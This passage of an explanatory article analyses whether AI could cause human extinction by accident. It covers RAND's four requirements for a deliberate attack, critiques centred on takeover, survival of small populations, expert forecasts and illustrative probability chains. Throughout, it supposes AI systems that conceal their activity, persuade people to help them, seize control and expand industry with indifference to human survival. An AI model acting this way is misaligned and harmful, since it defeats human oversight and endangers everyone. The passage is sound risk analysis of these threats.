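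The team concluded that an AI trying to cause extinction would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI would need the last of these because the disaster would leave survivors, and the AI would have to keep killing them after the society that supplied its electricity and spare parts had collapsed. Vermeer believes an AI lacking any one of the four would fail.

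### Could any of it happen by accident?

Vermeer concludes that "none of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." The report similarly says that extinction would be plausible in the three scenarios only if somebody intended it.

The claim that some people would survive is convincing for a single escaped pathogen that spreads from person to person. An accident in an AI's laboratory could plausibly start such an outbreak, but nothing would then deliberately spread the disease to the people it had missed. An isolated community could avoid infection by turning away every visitor, so humanity would very probably survive.

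Still, the study doesn't prove that no pathogen could kill everyone. The team analysed attacks and inferred that accidents wouldn't cause extinction, because even an attacker would find it so difficult. The inference is reasonable when the accident is a weaker version of an attack, such as a pathogen escaping. It is less reassuring about an organism that could persist everywhere without people, because no attacker would need to follow up.

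The geoengineering scenario is harder to reconcile with Vermeer's claim. According to The Sociable, RAND thinks it couldn't happen unintentionally because an operation on the necessary scale would have to be hidden from human observers. That reasoning is sound as long as people are in charge. In 2018, for example, atmospheric scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities took action.

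But an AI would have to hide the gases only if people could stop it from making them. An AI that had already taken over could release them openly as a by-product of manufacturing or cooling, and a growing industry could cross the threshold without aiming for it. Vermeer notes that the quantity needed is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. It is also only about a hundredth of the mass of carbon dioxide they emit in a year, without any wish to heat the planet. The gases last so long that leaks of three million tonnes a year would build up to about 300 million tonnes in a century. Today's industry makes far less than that, and an AI might have no use for so much.

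RAND did not model an AI industry that remade the planet for its own purposes. Such an industry might take farmland for solar panels or overheat the Earth with its waste heat, and it wouldn't need to meet the first of RAND's four requirements.

| RAND's requirement | Deliberate extinction | Escaped pathogen | Expanding AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | Needed | Absent | Absent |
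| Control of physical systems | Needed | A laboratory is enough | Needed across the planet |
| Human help and concealment | Needed | Not needed | Needed only while people could stop it |
| Operating without people | Needed | Not needed, but nothing pursues survivors | Needed |

An AI's expanding industry would reach a remote valley because the AI wanted the land or because heat and pollution spread there, whether or not the AI knew that anyone lived there. Incidental harm from industry is therefore a much more plausible cause of accidental extinction than an escaped disease, provided that the AI could take over and would expand that far.

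Vermeer's use of "accident" is also somewhat ambiguous. He allows that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". His claim therefore rules out extinction by an AI that isn't trying to cause it, but it doesn't rule out an AI that nobody meant to build causing extinction deliberately.

Vermeer has since become blunter about people who put numbers on the danger. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls their forecasts "prophecies" and says they all rely on critical assumptions nobody can test. The column uses his work to argue that people should worry about the humans behind AI instead, and it suggests that RAND thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. Vermeer did not go that far in Scientific American, where he wrote that it was not absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone.

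His complaint about untestable assumptions is fair, but it applies to sceptics too. Nobody can test how people would cope with an AI that controlled most of the world's industry. RAND's hypothesis was also worded in a way that made it easy for sceptics to defend, because a danger can be real even if nobody can describe a conclusive scenario.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity, objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could defeat humanity long before it was able to kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to gain control of it. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed as many as 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could take control by force, by persuasion or by paying people. Once in control, it could cause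 extinction by any method and over any length of time.

The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would restrict itself to the three methods RAND chose. Covering only those three is a limitation of the study, although RAND couldn't have analysed methods nobody had thought of. One person who replied to the Observatory accused it of changing the criteria, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods of extinction, and losing control to an AI doesn't make nuclear weapons any more lethal.

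That reply is right about the weapons themselves, but almost everything else in RAND's analysis changes if the AI controls humanity. In Vermeer's account, survivors move to new places, isolate themselves and start again, which people under an AI's control might not be free to do. The AI would also no longer have to hide, and it could spend centuries on what RAND imagined it doing in a single campaign.

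The Observatory had deliberate killing in mind, since it wrote of extinction "if desired", but its objection may be even more relevant to incidental harm. An AI in control could cause extinction without desiring it if its industry was making the planet uninhabitable and nobody could shut the industry down. If a pandemic began by accident after people had lost their laboratories, hospitals and governments, they would depend on the AI to make a vaccine, and an indifferent AI might not bother. But control would also allow an AI with even a slight concern for people to protect them with little effort, so the objection shows that control makes extinction possible rather than likely.

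### Could a collapse finish off the survivors?

A pandemic that left some people alive might still lead to extinction later. According to The Sociable, RAND acknowledged in its report that the risk of extinction could remain high after societal collapse even if enough people survived to restore the species, because the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

How the survivors were distributed would matter as much as how many there were. Suppose a disease reached everyone and spared one person in 10,000 at random, leaving about 820,000 survivors. A city of ten million would have about 1,000 of them, who could probably find each other and live for a while on stored food. A village of 1,000 people would have about a one in ten chance of having any survivors. If the 820,000 instead belonged to communities that had kept the disease out, they would still have their families,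 their tools and people who knew how to farm or fish.

Small populations can last a long time. Aboriginal Tasmanians, who probably numbered several thousand, lived cut off from the rest of humanity for around 10,000 years after rising seas separated Tasmania from the mainland. But they had skills for living there that survivors from a modern city would mostly lack. MacPhee and Greenwood put the minimum viable size of an animal population at roughly 50 to 500, below which chance events can destroy it. Vermeer's figure of a few thousand people leaves some margin above that, but only if they can reach one another.

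Many separate groups of survivors would make extinction less likely even if each group was fragile. If every group had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of all of them dying out would be 35% for 10 groups, 0.5% for 50 and 0.003% for 100. A common cause would remove much of this protection. A nuclear war during the collapse, for example, could make harvests fail and starve many groups at once.

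Natural catastrophes on that scale are so rare that survivors of a pandemic would probably have time to recover before one struck. A population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year, as small groups with plenty of land have sometimes done, would reach a million in about 530 years. One estimate puts the average interval between the largest volcanic eruptions at about 17,000 years, so the chance of one in that period would be about 3%. Such an eruption probably wouldn't kill everyone anyway. Slower growth would lengthen the dangerous period, but a pandemic followed by an unrelated natural disaster remains an unlikely route to extinction.

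AI could make the aftermath of a pandemic much more dangerous. RAND expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that relied on human repair crews would then stop working soon after the crews did, leaving the survivors free of it. But if it had its own robots and power stations, its industry could keep expanding after an accidental pandemic had destroyed the governments and armies that might have restrained it. The pandemic would be a blunder, and the survivors could later lose their land and a livable climate as a side effect of the AI's industry.

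## How likely do researchers and forecasters think it is?

None of the main surveys of AI risk includes a question about how likely an accidental extinction is. Some cover extinction from AI of any kind, some combine extinction and permanent loss of control in one question, and others cover disasters that most people would survive. The answers still set some limits, because an accidental extinction can't be more likely than extinction from all causes together.

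### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few projects with separate questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It brought together experts on the various threats and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes how 169 forecasters explained their estimates in writing and tried to persuade each other. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, which is slightly looser than the death of everyone.

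| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The figures for any cause are the headline result in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others because forecasters answered those questions only before and after the main tournament, and 14 specialists in biological risk took part the first time and 7 the second.

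The superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was much less likely than AI to cause human extinction. They gave a 0.8% chance that such a pathogen would kill more than 10% of people, which is 80 times the chance they gave of it causing extinction. For AI, the same ratio is only about six. Dividing one median by another is a crude method, but the difference fits RAND's view that a disease would probably leave survivors.

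According to Karger, the superforecasters and the experts disagreed most about AI, and months of argument hardly brought their views closer. The superforecasters had seen the experts' much higher estimates but were not persuaded by them.

### What AI researchers say

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Researchers answered its latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. About half the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

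The question behind the 10% figure covers both extinction and futures in which people live on without any say in what happens. A researcher who expected AI to take control and then look after people could therefore answer 50% while thinking extinction very unlikely. People often repeat the 10% as though it were a probability of death. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it as roughly a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all".

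To check whether the wording matters, AI Impacts gives researchers one of three versions of the question at random, including one limited to the next hundred years, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2023, every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. Other parts of the survey are much more sensitive to wording. Portfolio reports that the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Since researchers' answers can change this much with the wording, the difference between 5% and 10% may not mean much.

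The surveyed researchers also rated some of the routes to disaster separately, but only by how much each one concerned them. About 70% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI might help dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers suggest that more researchers worry about deliberate harm than about an accident like the ball bearing factory, but someone can be very concerned about a danger without thinking it could kill everyone.

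### Forecasts of smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Such a catastrophe could still leave more than seven billion people alive. The panel considered one scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

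| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress (experts' median) | Rapid progress (experts' median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts can't show whether experts have become more or less worried since the 2022 tournament, because the panel has different members and its questions depend on how fast AI improves.

The same panel expects ordinary accidents to cause disasters far smaller than extinction. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. As causes, forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, ahead of people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

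*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold for catastrophe far below 10% of the world's population. The team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks for the period up to 2030. They gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, assuming nobody took new precautions. MIT News gives the figure with precautions as 12%.

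"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Ian caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2022, so an event could meet the definition while killing very few people. The category of dangerous capabilities also combines misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the 21.5% can't be divided among them.

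### Estimates in the research literature

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of extinction comes closer to the two routes considered here. It describes an AI that is indifferent to human survival and kills everyone by changing the Earth's environment on a large scale, but gives no probability for this. It cites Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century, which are one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse as well as extinction, and the pandemic figure covers attacks as well as accidents.

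Others think one in 30 is much too high. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett called the chance of extinction from an engineered organism "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. The tournament's superforecasters gave an estimate more than 300 times lower than Ord's. David Thorstad has argued that Ord overestimates the risks from both engineered pandemics and climate change.

Thorstad has good reason to doubt the pandemic figure, because evidence that laboratories leak or that biology is becoming more powerful does little to show whether the last isolated communities would die. Ord says his numbers give only the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to treat them as partly guesswork.

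The review includes estimates for one purely accidental catastrophe, involving a particle collider. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, some people feared that it might create something that would destroy the Earth. Published estimates of the risk ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing any harm, but there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

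### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will become and whether people will keep control of it. Someone who thinks AI will never take over has no reason to estimate whether a takeover would cause extinction by accident. The panel's estimate for 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Views on control vary at least as widely. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers an AI catastrophe far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

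The available historical base rates can't settle the argument because they are for different dangers. One estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 per century. Asteroids and volcanoes therefore rarely wipe out species like ours, but our ancestors never faced anything more intelligent than themselves. Records of laboratory escapes are more relevant, but they include no extinctions and few organisms that were new to people.

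The results also depend on who replied. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10% replied. Researchers who put the risk at 10% or more gave 51% of the answers. If they were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only about 34% of everyone invited. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they were busy at leading AI companies, they would make up about 68%. Portfolio says that researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented, because the companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its invitees.

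The effect is larger when people choose to attend an event about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of researchers. Self-selection probably explains part of the difference, but the Harvard question was also worded slightly differently, and AI had improved in the meantime.

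The 50 Nordic researchers and experts surveyed by a Swedish newspaper disagreed about the risk, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put the probability of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, agrees with much of that last view but still gives numbers. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. He also said there were countless ways an AI could get rid of people "if it wanted to", so his figure includes deliberate killing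 and may be mostly that.

Similar estimates from different sources may not be independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answers probably reflect published polls in their training data, so they add almost nothing to the evidence. People who have read the same polls may also be repeating those numbers.

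### An illustration for incidental harm

Greenblatt's estimates make it possible to attach a rough number to one kind of accidental extinction. He gave a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone if misaligned AI systems had already taken over. Multiplying this by the chance of a takeover gives the overall risk from that route:

P(extinction from expansion) = P(takeover) × P(extinction from expansion | takeover)

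The calculation is only an illustration because both inputs are guesses. The rows below use Greenblatt's original figure, his later, more pessimistic one, and the figure of nearly 40% that his argument gives without trades with aliens or simulators. The first row is for a sceptic who thinks an AI in control would almost always spare some people.

| Chance that expansion kills everyone after a takeover | 5% chance of takeover | 15% chance of takeover | 30% chance of takeover |
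|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sceptic) | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 15% (Greenblatt's original) | 0.75% | 2.25% | 4.5% |
| 25% (Greenblatt's later) | 1.25% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| 40% (no trades) | 2% | 6% | 12% |

Greenblatt's original figure gives a risk of extinction of 0.75% if a takeover has a 5% chance and 4.5% if it has a 30% chance. Even 0.75% is about twice the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction of any kind, so they must have thought a takeover less likely than 5%, or extinction after one less likely than Greenblatt does, or both. The estimates also cover different periods, since the tournament's forecasts ended at 2100 and Greenblatt allows 300 years after a takeover.

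We can also work backwards from forecasts of AI extinction to the chance of takeover they imply. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from all causes after a takeover at about 25%. If every AI extinction followed a takeover, the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply a takeover chance of about 1.5%, and the experts' 3% would imply 12%. Greenblatt attributes about three-fifths of the 25% to incidental harm. The same share of the two groups' forecasts would be roughly 0.2% for the superforecasters and 1.8% for the experts. Neither group endorsed these implied figures, and some members may have been thinking of people using AI as a weapon.

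Multiplying averages from a divided group can be misleading. Suppose half the experts think a takeover has a 2% chance of happening and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it happened, while the other half say 50% and 60%. The averages are 26% and 32.5%, which multiply to about 8%. But the two halves put the total risk at 0.1% and 30%, which average about 15%. The error arises because people who expect AI systems to seize power also tend to expect them to care little about humans.

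The formula also leaves out expansion without a takeover. In Critch and Tsimerman's economic scenario, people lose their influence gradually and partly through legal means, which may not count as a takeover in Greenblatt's sense. Adding such cases would raise the total.

### An illustration for an escaped pathogen

For a pathogen, the chain has four steps. During this century, AI-run research must make a dangerous organism that nobody wanted, the organism must escape, the escape must start a pandemic, and the pandemic must leave no survivors:

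P(extinction) = P(made) × P(escapes | made) × P(pandemic | escapes) × P(no survivors | pandemic)

The first three numbers below are invented. The last is based on the superforecasters' medians, which imply that about one in 80 engineered pandemics killing over 10% of people would cause human extinction. If one in ten accidental pandemics killed that many, about one in 800 would cause extinction, so the table starts from one in 1,000.

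| Case | Made | Escapes | Pandemic | No survivors | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 25% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Organism certain to be made | 100% | 20% | 25% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Escape certain | 20% | 100% | 25% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pandemic certain after escape | 20% | 20% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| First three steps all certain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
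| Survival less likely | 20% | 20% | 25% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Survival more likely | 20% | 20% | 25% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

The starting estimates put the chance of an accidental pandemic at 1%, which would be alarming in itself, and the chance of extinction a thousand times lower. Even if the pandemic were certain, the chance of extinction could be no higher than the last factor. That factor is also the hardest to estimate. Reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand or more, whereas changing the first three factors could raise the starting result by at most a factor of a hundred.

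A calculation like this shows what someone's estimates imply. Anyone who gives a 1% chance of an accidental pandemic and a 0.5% chance of extinction from one must think that half of such pandemics would kill everybody. But the calculation doesn't show whether the estimates are right, and they are still guesses even when they include a decimal point.

The steps may also depend on each other. An AI careless enough to make a dangerous organism without noticing may also be careless about containing it, so the escape figure should be estimated for that AI rather than for a typical laboratory. The table also leaves out organisms that destroy food supplies instead of infecting people. The figure in the last column should be much higher for an organism that could live permanently in soil or water, as some scientists fear mirror bacteria might, than for a disease that spreads only between people.

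The last figure would probably also be higher after a takeover. Suppose nine in ten accidental pandemics happen while people are in control, and one in 1,000 of those leaves no survivors. The other tenth happen under an indifferent AI, and one in 20 of those leaves no survivors. About one pandemic in 170 would then end humanity, and 85% of the extinction risk would come from pandemics that happened after people had lost control.
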